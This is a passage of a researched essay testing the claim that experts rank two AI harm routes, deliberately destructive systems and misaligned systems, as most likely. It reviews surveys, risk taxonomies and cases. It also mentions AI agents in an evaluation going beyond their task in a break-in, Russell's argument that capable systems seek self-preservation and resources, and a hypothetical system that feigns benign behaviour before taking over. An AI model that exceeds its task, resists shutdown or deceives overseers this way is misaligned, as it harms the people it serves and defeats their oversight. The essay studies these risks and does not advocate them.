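# What expert surveys say about how AI is most likely to cause serious harm

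## The claim that experts consider two scenarios most likely

Since the early 1970s, researchers have surveyed experts about what they expect from artificial intelligence (AI). In the older surveys, they mostly asked when machines would match human abilities, and sometimes also whether the result would be good or bad for humanity. In more recent studies, they ask about specific routes to harm, such as an attack with an AI-designed virus or a system that escapes its operators' control.

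The claim that experts consider two scenarios most likely was already widespread before most of those recent studies appeared. In one, someone programs an AI to do something devastating. In the other, someone programs an AI to do something beneficial and it finds a destructive way to do it.

### Where the sentence comes from

The claim that "experts think two scenarios most likely" comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a web page for general readers. The institute is a think tank founded in 2014 that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. According to the page, most researchers agree that a superintelligent AI (one better than people at every mental task) is unlikely to love or hate anyone, and that there is no reason to expect it to become kind or cruel on purpose.

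The institute's example of the first scenario is autonomous weapons, which are programmed to kill. In the wrong hands, they could cause mass casualties. An arms race could also lead to an unintended AI war. Designers would make these weapons very hard to switch off so that an enemy could not disable them, but this might also cause the people who deployed them to lose control. The institute adds that this danger exists even with narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task, and grows as systems become more intelligent and autonomous. It is less clear which uses of AI other than weapons belong in this scenario.

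The second scenario is an example of what researchers call misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. For example, a passenger who tells an obedient car to get to the airport as fast as possible might arrive chased by helicopters and covered in vomit, because the car did literally what the passenger asked. On a larger scale, a superintelligent system in charge of an ambitious geoengineering project might wreck ecosystems as a side effect and treat human attempts to stop it as a threat.

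The Future of Life Institute's *Our content*, an index of the institute's publications, dates the page to 14 November 2015, and in June 2026 it still listed the page under essential reading. The page recommends talks from a 2017 conference, so the institute has revised it at least once, and some lines may be newer than 2015. A blogger posted the sentence in December 2019 under the title *How can be artificial intelligence be dangerous?* (2019), so its wording is roughly seven to eleven years old.

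Other organisations have repeated the claim. The news agency Pressenza republished the page's opening sections, including both scenarios, with a link to the original. A Maltese government cybersecurity site carries MITA's *How can AI be dangerous?*, which repeats the sentence almost word for word and gives no source. The Maltese version omits the arms race and the geoengineering project, and replaces the helicopters with ten police cars and a court sentence for reckless driving. It also drops the word "superintelligent", which turns a remark about a hypothetical future machine into one about AI in general. These sites all repeat one page, though a reader who finds the sentence on several of them might take them for independent sources.

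That page cites no survey or named expert for the claim. The only polls the Future of Life Institute mentions there are about when human-level AI will arrive. At a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, for example, the median guess was 2045, and some researchers guessed it would take hundreds of years or more. The institute concluded from such polls that the leading experts disagree, "so we simply don't know". It adds no such caution to the sentence about the two scenarios. The writers were probably summarising arguments they knew well from colleagues, which is reasonable in an introduction but is weaker evidence than a count of what experts believe.

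### The two paths in 2026

The pairing has outlived the page. On its current overview page, the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*, the institute still warns that militaries could lose control of a system designed to do harm, and that an AI with an altruistic task could pursue it by destructive means. It no longer ranks the two as most likely. It adds terrorists who use AI as an assistant, and tells readers not to "fixate on one particular method of harm", because the risk comes from greater intelligence itself. (The same page attributes a belief about extinction to "more than half of AI experts", which concerns the size of the risk and leaves the route open.)

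A similar claim appeared in the news in September 2026, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill everyone within a decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* says experts "generally worry about two broad paths", in which humans either turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Unlike in the institute's claim, the first path includes people using AI to help them make biological or chemical weapons, a misuse that does not require a machine with orders to kill. Axios also describes what experts worry about, rather than what they consider most likely, and people can worry most about a scenario they think improbable if it would be bad enough. Axios cites no survey and cautions that no scientific method can determine the odds of AI killing off humanity.

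Other writers often list a different number of routes. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 journal article, lists three: AI in warfare, AI that speeds up other dangerous sciences such as biology, and loss of control over a system with superhuman abilities. *How AI could put humanity at risk*, a 2026 Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, describes four, including a takeover of the internet by a swarm of AI agents. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, ranked five by probability. Walsh considered social breakdown the most probable, with AI destroying jobs, spreading misinformation and fracturing politics until society can no longer support human life at scale. This is structural harm, which comes from how AI changes institutions rather than from a single culprit or malfunction, and it fits neither of the institute's scenarios. Walsh's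 list is one professor's judgement and, like the institute's, is not based on polling.

### What would have to be true

The sentence packs several factual claims together, and evidence could support some of them and sink others.

1. There is an identifiable group of people who are experts on how AI might cause serious harm.
2. Somebody asked them.
3. They ranked scenarios by likelihood, as opposed to importance or how much worry each deserves.
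4. These two scenarios came out on top.
5. Most of the experts agree on that ranking.

Survey respondents may not be experts on every scenario they rate. Someone who builds language models, for example, may know little about virology or nuclear command. The ranking also depends on which options the questionnaire offers. If it offers only two scenarios, those two will come top, and if it splits "weapons" into six entries, each may rank lower. A scenario can also rank first with a probability of only 1%, if all the others score lower. Finally, an average can hide disagreement. If half of a group gives a scenario 90% and the other half gives it 10%, the mean is 50%, which nobody in the group believes.

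### How researchers collect expert opinion

The simplest instrument is the one-off survey, in which researchers send a questionnaire to a list of people, each person answers alone, and the researchers combine the answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports one such survey, conducted among AI researchers in 2016. A one-off survey can reach many people cheaply, but it is prone to non-response bias, the error that arises when the people who answer think differently from those who don't.

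In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see one another's answers and reasons, and they may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts, including their comments on AI that pursues its own goals. One view was that AI has no goals of its own, so the harm comes from human values imprinted on the model. Another participant counted any harmful action outside human intention as "pursuing a goal". Two people with these views could give the same rating and mean different things by it, which would not be apparent if the study collected only ratings. The risk with a Delphi study is that people move towards the group's answer for the sake of agreeing.

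Forecasting panels ask for the probability that a clearly defined event will happen by a set date, such as an AI-related accident killing a stated number of people by 2030. Once the date has passed, anyone can check the forecasts against what happened, though very rare disasters offer few chances to do so. Some panels, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), survey the same people repeatedly.

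Signed statements are weaker evidence. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to The Week's *How could AI cause human extinction?*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support, has 134,015 signatures by the Future of Life Institute's count. Signatures show that people accept a statement's wording, but not how many others read it and declined to sign, or which route to disaster the signatories expect.

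Most of these studies summarize many answers with one number, and the result can depend heavily on which number they use. Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, and the mean, the sum divided by five, is 20%. If the most worried expert changes 82% to 32%, the mean halves to 10% and the median stays at 5%. Both are valid summaries, but the median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, whereas one very high answer, even a typing error, can raise the mean a lot.

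### An early survey of outcomes

A survey on the consequences of advanced AI already existed when the institute put its page online. Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, and described it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a short version of which came out in 2014. The four groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Of 549 people, 170 answered.

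Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that there would one day be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The mean answers, in per cent, were:

| Group | Extremely good | Good on balance | Roughly neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
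|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI conferences | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Greek association | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| Most-cited authors | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| Everyone | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The overall estimate of 18% for it depends heavily on who replied. About two thirds of the answers came from the first two groups, which gave by far the highest probabilities. Their members had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. Some people refused on principle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether the majority who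 did not reply thought differently. They said they aimed to "gauge the perception" rather than make well-founded predictions.

The survey also provides a real example of how a median and mean can differ. Respondents were asked for the year by which such a machine would have a 50% chance of existing. Their median answer was 2040, and the mean was 2081. They could pick any year up to 5000, so a few very late guesses made the mean about four decades later than the median.

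The questionnaire did not ask how a bad outcome would come about, but popular accounts supplied an explanation. In December 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reported the 8% figure from the most-cited authors in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He warned that people who build AI are not experts at long-term forecasting. Later in the article, he explained that a machine might wipe out humanity as a side effect of using all available resources for its goal. This is close to the second of the two scenarios, and it appeared eleven months before the page that says experts consider them most likely. Muehlhauser presented it as an argument, but a hurried reader could easily attribute it to the scientists in the survey.

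Later surveys also did not ask what would lead to each outcome. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reprints the question that researchers put to AI specialists in 2016 and again in 2019, with the same five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2016 the median answer for "extremely bad" was 5%. The difference from the 18% in 2013 does not show that experts had become less worried, because the 2013 figure is a mean, the 2016 figure is a median, and different people answered. The 2016 medians for the five outcomes add up to only 80%, although each respondent's answers had to total 100%, because the middle answer for each outcome can come from a different person.

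A much older poll came closer to asking how AI might cause harm. Müller and Bostrom quote the AI researcher Donald Michie, who in 1973 described a poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists. Among those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial. Judging by Michie's short account, the poll didn't ask about other scenarios, so the answers can't show whether those scientists thought a takeover more likely than a war fought with intelligent weapons.

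## What counts as a system built to cause damage

To ask experts how likely the institute's first scenario is, researchers would have to decide what it includes besides autonomous weapons. "Programmed to do something devastating" could also describe a computer virus, a hacked delivery drone or perhaps a chatbot that helps a murderer.

A system built to cause damage is an AI system whose makers or operators give it the aim of destroying, killing or disabling. A machine can have such an aim without wanting anything. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, whose behaviour is easiest to explain by saying it has the goal of hitting its target, whether or not it experiences anything.

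A system built to cause damage can have a legitimate aim. A drone that an army lawfully uses to destroy an invader's tank meets the definition. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) illustrates why it is hard to define dangerous systems by their malevolence. People in the West might call an AI that Islamic State designed to enforce Sharia law malevolent, and Islamic State might say the same of a Western AI that enforces liberal democracy. People can agree that a system's makers meant it to kill even if they disagree about whether it is evil.

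Some very harmful systems fall outside the definition. A government that uses AI for mass surveillance or propaganda may do lasting damage to political freedom without telling the system to destroy, kill or disable anything.

### Three questions to ask of any case

1. Who had the destructive aim? It could be the maker, the operator, a thief who stole or hacked the system, or the system itself.
2. Did the makers build the system for harm, or did someone turn it to harm later?
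3. Did the damage stay within what the people behind it intended?

Whether a case meets the definition depends mainly on who had the aim of causing damage. The system's makers and operators count, and a thief counts as an operator while giving the system orders. If the aim arose in the system without anyone giving it, the case is misalignment. In a survey, someone who worries about arms manufacturers and someone who worries about hackers may tick the same box. Damage that goes further than anyone intended may also involve a loss of control.

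Yampolskiy points out that flipping one sign in the function that scores its results could be enough to make a system meant to cure cancer maximise the number of cancer cases instead. If a hacker flips the sign, the hacker has turned a harmless system into one with a destructive aim. If a stray cosmic ray flips the relevant bit in the hardware, which is very unlikely but possible, the change is an accident. The system might behave identically in both cases, so an observer could not classify it from its behaviour alone. In a case of misalignment, the sign would be correct, but a system told to reduce the number of people with cancer might do so by killing patients.

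The three questions separate the main categories as follows:

| Category | Who had the destructive aim? | Built for harm or turned to it? | Did the damage stay within what people intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System built to cause damage | A maker, operator or thief, who gave it to the system | Either | Sometimes |
| Misuse of a general-purpose model | A user, who asks the model for help | Turned to it | Usually |
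| Misalignment | Nobody, or only the system itself | Usually neither | No |
| Accident | Nobody | Usually neither | No |
| Structural harm | Nobody | Neither | No, though each system may have worked as its owner wished |

Misalignment and accident get almost the same answers, so telling them apart takes a further question about the model's competence. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes models that succeed at something people don't want from models that fail at something people do want. The first kind is misalignment and the second is accident. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who studied loss of control for Apollo Research, call the second kind "pure malfunctions" and argue that they might still happen occasionally even if researchers solved misalignment.

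Structural harm can happen without a malfunction or a system with the wrong aim. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of competition, which can produce results that none of the competitors want, because the behaviour that survives best will spread. AI may intensify the competition.

A system can be dangerous when it is released without having been built to cause damage. Yampolskiy describes sabotage during development, when a programmer, a tester or even a janitor with access makes the software unsafe, although its makers intended it for a harmless purpose. The 2017 paper *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* makes a simpler distinction between two ways people can abuse AI, which are hacking an existing system and deliberately creating an unethical one.

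### Hard cases

An autonomous weapon that hits the right target fits the definition, because its makers built it to kill and its operator intended the damage. Many people would still hesitate to call this an AI disaster, since the AI worked. Yampolskiy considered it important to distinguish a "malevolent AI" from a slightly more effective weapon. For surveys about catastrophic harm, scale may matter more than the label. One strike would fall far below the usual thresholds, but a massacre with a hundred thousand drones could pass them even if every drone worked correctly.

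If the weapon escalates a conflict or fails to follow an order to return, it is still a system built to cause damage, because people gave it that aim. It may also count as a loss of control, depending on the definition, because the damage has gone beyond what those people intended. Among the definitions that Stix and colleagues reviewed, the one in the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement on research priorities, requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. A drone swarm that failed to follow orders for an hour and then ran out of fuel could count under a looser definition but not under the stricter one. In defence documents, loss of control can also mean that an adversary has gained control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, which might then do exactly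 what its new operator wants.

A war can also escalate because of a system that nobody built to hurt anyone. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a Russian AI monitoring system malfunctions during a military exercise and sets off a false alarm. NATO responds with a pre-emptive strike, and the war that follows involves AI-driven drones and tactical nuclear weapons. If a questionnaire allowed only one answer, an expert would have to classify this case either as an accident, because the monitoring system failed, or as harm from systems built to cause damage, because of the drones.

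A poisoner who asks a general-purpose chatbot for information is misusing it. The poisoner wants someone dead but never gives the model the aim of killing, and a person carries out the poisoning. If a laboratory instead trained a model specifically to design poisons for use on people, its makers would have built it for killing, even if it gave the same answer as the chatbot and someone else still had to administer the poison.

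ChaosGPT shows that building a destructive system may take little work. In April 2023 an anonymous user took Auto-GPT, an open-source program that lets a language model plan and carry out a series of steps, and gave it goals that included destroying humanity. ChaosGPT looked up powerful weapons online and posted threatening messages on Twitter, but it hurt nobody. It meets the definition because its operator gave it a destructive aim, and it is also an example of misuse of a general-purpose model. The user was probably joking, but the definition depends on the aim people give a system, whether or not they share it. A much more capable agent with the same instructions might have done far more damage than the user wanted.

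Yampolskiy predicted in 2015 that people would be able to buy AI software off the shelf and "just add goals", which would make it much easier to create a system meant to cause damage. The words "programmed" and "built" suggest a weapons project with engineers and a budget. They fit less well now than when the institute put its page online, because an operator can give an agent a destructive aim in one sentence of plain English.

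The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved both orders to attack and misalignment. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation went beyond their task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the research nonprofit METR.

### Earlier classifications of dangerous AI

Yampolskiy's taxonomy sorts AI systems by how they became dangerous and by whether this happened before or after deployment. It has eight categories:

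| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Robot soldiers, cyber weapons, sabotage | Hacking, orders to do something harmful |
| By mistake | Bugs, badly chosen goals | Misunderstood commands, faults that nobody noticed |
| Environment | A finished system from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A hardware fault, such as a flipped bit |
| Independently | A self-improving system that develops goals of its own | A superhuman system that pretends to be benign and later takes over |

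Yampolskiy argues that the deliberate design of dangerous AI is the most important problem in AI safety. Someone who wants an AI to be dangerous can include every other kind of fault on purpose, which would make it the most dangerous type of AI and the hardest to defend against. He also thinks this problem remains even if sceptics are right that the supposed dangers of future AI are side effects that may never appear in real systems, because this designer would be trying to make the system dangerous.

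The reply to the sceptics seems right to me as far as it goes, since armies already develop robots to kill people.

The argument about severity is weaker. A malicious designer could do more damage than a careless one with equal skill and resources, but large companies build the most capable systems. The argument doesn't establish how many people want to build a destructive AI or whether they could match those companies.

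Yampolskiy also thought that the film plot in which an AI becomes self-aware and rebels was probably the least likely path to dangerous AI. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), which he co-wrote, lists deliberate actions by unethical people, engineering mistakes, and the system's environment as much more likely causes. The first two resemble the institute's pair. The taxonomy appeared in November 2015, the same month as the institute's page, and Yampolskiy thanks the institute for part of his funding. This shows that a similar ranking was circulating among people close to the institute, though not that the page's writers took the idea from him. Yampolskiy based his ranking on his own judgement, not on a survey.

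The taxonomy doesn't distinguish damage that people intended from damage that went beyond what they intended. A weapon that works as intended and one that starts an unwanted war would both go under "on purpose", although Yampolskiy accepts that most problems fit several categories.

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) reduces the causes to two, intentional and unintentional on the designer's part. It also lists eleven kinds of people and organisations that might create a "malevolent" AI on purpose, including armies, criminals and doomsday cults. This category is much wider than systems built to cause damage, because several of these creators would not need to give a system a destructive aim. For example, a corporation wants a monopoly, and people who deny that AI is risky might ignore precautions to prove their point, which would make any disaster an accident. The paper also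 describes "unfriendly" AI as including systems that are merely neutral towards human needs.

### How studies draw the line

Researchers who survey experts have categorized the risks differently. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios. Their estimates varied widely. None of the five scenarios was a system built to cause damage, though "war" and "misuse" came closest.

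"War" meant a war between humans that developments in AI had made worse, leading to a catastrophe that would not have happened without those developments. People had to cause the catastrophe deliberately, whether with AI-enabled, nuclear or other weapons. "Misuse" meant intentional misuse of AI by one or more actors, except in a war that would not have happened without developments in AI. A killer drone therefore belonged under "war" if AI had helped to cause the war it was used in, but could belong under "misuse" if that war would have happened anyway. Even a war fought entirely with old nuclear missiles could count as "war" if it would not have happened without AI.

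A third scenario, "superintelligence", involved a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity. Its description did not specify where the goals came from, so it could include a system that someone had deliberately made hostile. In a discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, its researchers acknowledged problems with overlap between the scenarios, so the survey's figures for "war" and "misuse" can't simply be added to get a probability for the institute's first scenario.

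Martin started from the same survey and divided up the harms that did not involve an AI takeover. In this scheme, misuse covers any catastrophe in which human decisions are the main cause. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks*, that includes reckless deployment without adequate safeguards as well as intentional harm. Martin's main categories are:

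- War, including wars that begin through unintended escalation.
- Totalitarianism, in which AI helps a bad value system gain lasting control over most or all of humanity.
- Decay, in which AI makes civilisation more fragile without a single decisive war or takeover.

Martin sorts scenarios by how they end, so the decay category includes both terrorists with AI-designed weapons and unrest over lost jobs. Much of what Martin calls misuse is structural harm as defined in the table above. Martin rated decay as highly plausible and war as only moderately plausible, but considered war the biggest threat overall because it has clearer routes to mass destruction. Martin describes these ratings as first impressions.

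The broadest attempt to sort AI risks is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, coded 1,480 of them by three properties:

| Property | Codes | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI / human / other | 42% / 38% / 21% |
| Intent | Intentional / unintentional / other | 35% / 35% / about 30% |
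| Timing | After deployment / before deployment / other | 62% / 13% / 25% |

Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the one pursuing the goal can be an AI. The risk from an AI that deceives its users to reach its own goal could therefore count as intentional, even if nobody programmed it to deceive. An unintentional risk can come from a human mistake, without any AI developing a destructive method. The equal shares of intentional and unintentional risks, about one third each, therefore don't correspond to the institute's two scenarios, in which harm comes from bad aims or from good aims that go wrong. For the remaining 30% or so of the risks, the sources did not make the intent clear.

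The percentages are also based on how often documents describe a risk, and the repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is. If ten classifications mention weapons, weapons get ten entries, however likely that risk is. Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested whether independent users would sort new risks in the same way.

The 2026 Delphi study took its 24 kinds of risk from this repository. Two of them are relevant to systems built to cause damage, and the study's experts rated both among the five most severe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, "weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI as a tool, for example to write malware, design biological weapons or deploy autonomous ones. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or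 unintended failure. The study puts a harm in the weapons category if it requires a human to use the AI as a weapon.

The study acknowledges that the weapons and dangerous capabilities categories overlap, and that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. The weapons category also includes both chatbots that advise poisoners and autonomous drones. A high rating for it shows that experts fear people with destructive aims, but not whether they expect those people to give a machine that aim or ask it for advice. A high rating for dangerous capabilities shows even less about aims, because it could come from an expert who fears terrorists or one who fears a misaligned AI.

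### Whether the two scenarios cover everything

The two scenarios, as the institute worded them, leave out many cases. A system that breaks down doesn't fit the second scenario, because it hasn't developed a destructive method. The chatbot that advises a poisoner fits neither, because it was not programmed to do something devastating and did not invent a destructive plan to meet its goal of answering questions.

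Structural harm is the hardest kind to fit into the category of systems built to cause damage. If thousands of companies automate jobs and the result is mass unemployment and political collapse, every system may have done the harmless task its owner gave it. Chin draws on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small failures in a complex, tightly connected system can interact and cause a catastrophe even if each part seems to work as intended. Chin also surveys earlier classifications, including one with four headings (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and others with two, three or six, and considers these choices fairly subjective.

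A defender of the two scenarios could reply that every harm comes from either a bad aim, where someone wanted the harm, or a bad method, where the harm resulted from how people or machines pursued something else. On this view, the companies that automated the jobs had an acceptable aim, profit, but a bad method. The division can also be useful in practice. For intentional harm, Chin recommends measures such as checking who a company's customers are and securing its models against theft. For unintentional harm, Chin recommends clearer accountability and analysis of what caused past failures.

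I think the reply works only by changing what the second scenario means.

 

In the institute's version the AI itself develops the destructive method, but in the unemployment example the method comes from the companies or the market as a whole. Giving each AI system better goals would not help in that case if the systems already do what their owners want.

The wider reading also makes the original claim impossible to test. If every conceivable disaster counts as either a bad aim or a bad method, there is no third scenario for experts to rate as more likely. A survey can test the claim only if the two scenarios are narrow enough that experts could rate another as more likely, and if the questionnaire lists accidents, misuse of general-purpose models and structural harm as separate answers.

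## Which scenarios AI researchers worry about, and how they divide the risk

Surveys of AI researchers list several kinds of harm separately, but they mostly ask how much concern each one deserves rather than how likely it is. The best-known series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), goes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

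The latest survey answers date from December 2024 but were published only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the survey's organisers wrote to 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. They analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The most common worry was AI making false information easy to spread, for example through deepfakes, which 83% thought deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years. 77% thought the same of AI manipulating public opinion on a large scale. Between 69% and 72% had this level of concern about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and growing inequality.

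Two scenarios about AI with the wrong goals came far behind, at 46% and 43%, though Portfolio does not make clear which scenario got which figure. In one, a powerful system whose goals are not set correctly causes a catastrophe. In the other, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals gain great power and reduce people's say in decisions. These are the ESPAI scenarios closest to the Future of Life Institute's second scenario, in which a beneficial system finds a destructive method.

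Journalists have paid more attention to the same survey's overall risk estimates. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on AI company employees who fear human extinction, cites only the median estimate of 10% and the average of 18% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Those figures cover every route to such an outcome, so readers can't tell from them which route the researchers had in mind.

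### The eleven scenarios of 2023

The organisers have described the previous round in much more detail. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (published in a journal in October 2025), reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. All of them had published in 2022 at one of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR.

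The organisers found email addresses for 20,066 authors, of which 18,459 worked, and 15% of the authors at those addresses responded. Respondents were paid $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. The organisers had first tested payment on two small groups, and the paid group responded much more often than the unpaid one. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, because mentioning danger would have given people with strong views about risk more reason to open it.

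To fit in more topics, the organisers gave most questions to a random subset of respondents, so no one answered the whole questionnaire. The question about scenarios went to 1,345 people. Because the subsets were random, splitting the questions up this way makes the figures a little less precise but doesn't bias them. According to AI Impacts, an average of 96% of the people shown each ordinary question answered it.

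People rated their concern about each of eleven scenarios as none, a little, substantial or extreme. The table ranks the scenarios by how many people chose "extreme".

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion | 79% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% |
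| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Bias in AI systems makes unjust situations worse | over 30% |
| A powerful AI's goals are not set right, causing a catastrophe | over 30% |
| People interact less with other humans | over 30% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions | over 30% |
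| Near-full automation makes people struggle to find meaning | over 30% |

The order changes a little with the measure. Dangerous groups tie for third place if "substantial" and "extreme" count together, and come fifth if only "extreme" counts. With 1,345 answers, chance could move a figure near 73% up or down by about two points, so the order of the third, fourth and fifth scenarios is not firm. The gap between these three and false information is much larger than two points. The top five were also the same in 2024, when authors from a different year answered.

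None of the eleven scenarios is about autonomous weapons, although Grace and colleagues mention them among the topics their survey covered. Respondents who feared drone swarms most could say so only under "other", an option just 115 people used. The scenario about engineered viruses comes closest, but it also covers misuse of general-purpose models. The ESPAI therefore can't show where researchers would have placed the institute's first scenario.

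### What a concern rating can and cannot show

Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may seem concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that their results don't show which. A researcher might tick "extreme" for deepfakes because they are already everywhere, and also for an engineered virus that has a 1% chance of appearing, because it could kill millions of people.

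Concern ratings still allow a weak inference about likelihood when the worse of two outcomes gets less concern. Suppose a person's concern rises with both the probability and the badness of an event. If they think an AI catastrophe would be worse than a flood of deepfakes but deserves less concern, they must also think it less likely. Many respondents probably reason roughly like this, which would explain why a scenario with "catastrophe" in its description came seventh. But it is unsurprising that they would think deepfakes more likely than a catastrophe, and the inference doesn't help rank the routes to catastrophe against one another.

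The scenarios also differ in how far they go toward actual harm. "AI makes it easy to spread false information" describes something AI could already do when people answered. "AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools" ends before anybody uses the tools. The scenario about badly set goals includes a catastrophe, so more things have to go wrong before it comes true. If the questionnaire had asked about an engineered virus that killed a hundred million people, fewer respondents might have called it likely, though they might have found it more alarming.

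Questions about jobs show a similar pattern. In 2023 polls of the American public, 75% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 68% considered mass unemployment an important concern. Among the researchers, 47% were seriously concerned about automation that "leaves most people economically powerless". Grace and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from how severe an outcome each wording implies.

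The 2023 survey also asked about the idea behind the institute's second scenario. The question summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces. Russell argues that if a system controls many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values when doing so improves its score even slightly. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be terrible for them even though the system did exactly what its objective specified. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He adds that any sufficiently capable system will act to keep itself in existence and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

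Of the 1,322 people who judged this argument, 54% said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, while 14% said the problem was not real or not important. Most (57%) also thought the problem was harder than other problems in AI. They were split on how valuable it was to work on the problem now: 31% said more valuable than other problems, 30% said less, and the rest said about the same.

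A majority of researchers took the mechanism seriously, but a catastrophe caused by wrongly set goals ranked well down the list of concerns. These answers are compatible, just as an engineer can consider metal fatigue a very important problem in aviation and still expect very few crashes from it, partly because other engineers are working on it.

About 650 respondents also estimated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer fell below "even chance". Grace and colleagues note that a prominent argument for extinction-level danger depends on this trait. But the answer can't be converted into a probability for the second scenario, because an AI could seek power without causing a catastrophe, and a badly specified objective could lead an AI to do great damage without seeking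 power.

In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The question covered only AI's own decisions, so it excluded cases such as a person using AI to make a virus. Respondents who agreed that a catastrophe was "plausible" may also have had very different probabilities in mind, such as 2% or 40%.

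### Asking for one worry instead of eleven

Another large survey suggests that researchers worry much less about AI escaping control. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. They present this as a corrective to AI safety researchers' emphasis on long-term, speculative dangers.

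They found their participants through a preprint server, a site where researchers post papers before or without journal publication. From AI papers posted there between January 2020 and February 2024, they compiled a list of 165,226 authors. They invited a random 99,516 of them in June and July 2024 and did not pay participants. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed the 4,260 completed responses, about 4% of the people invited. AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey, compares the 4% figure with its own 15%.

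The survey asked about harms in two ways. First, participants picked from a list of negative effects AI could have on people's lives. Their top three were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The list came from a 2023 government survey of the British public, who chose the same top three. Researchers ranked reduced social contact fourth, while the public ranked worse customer service fourth.

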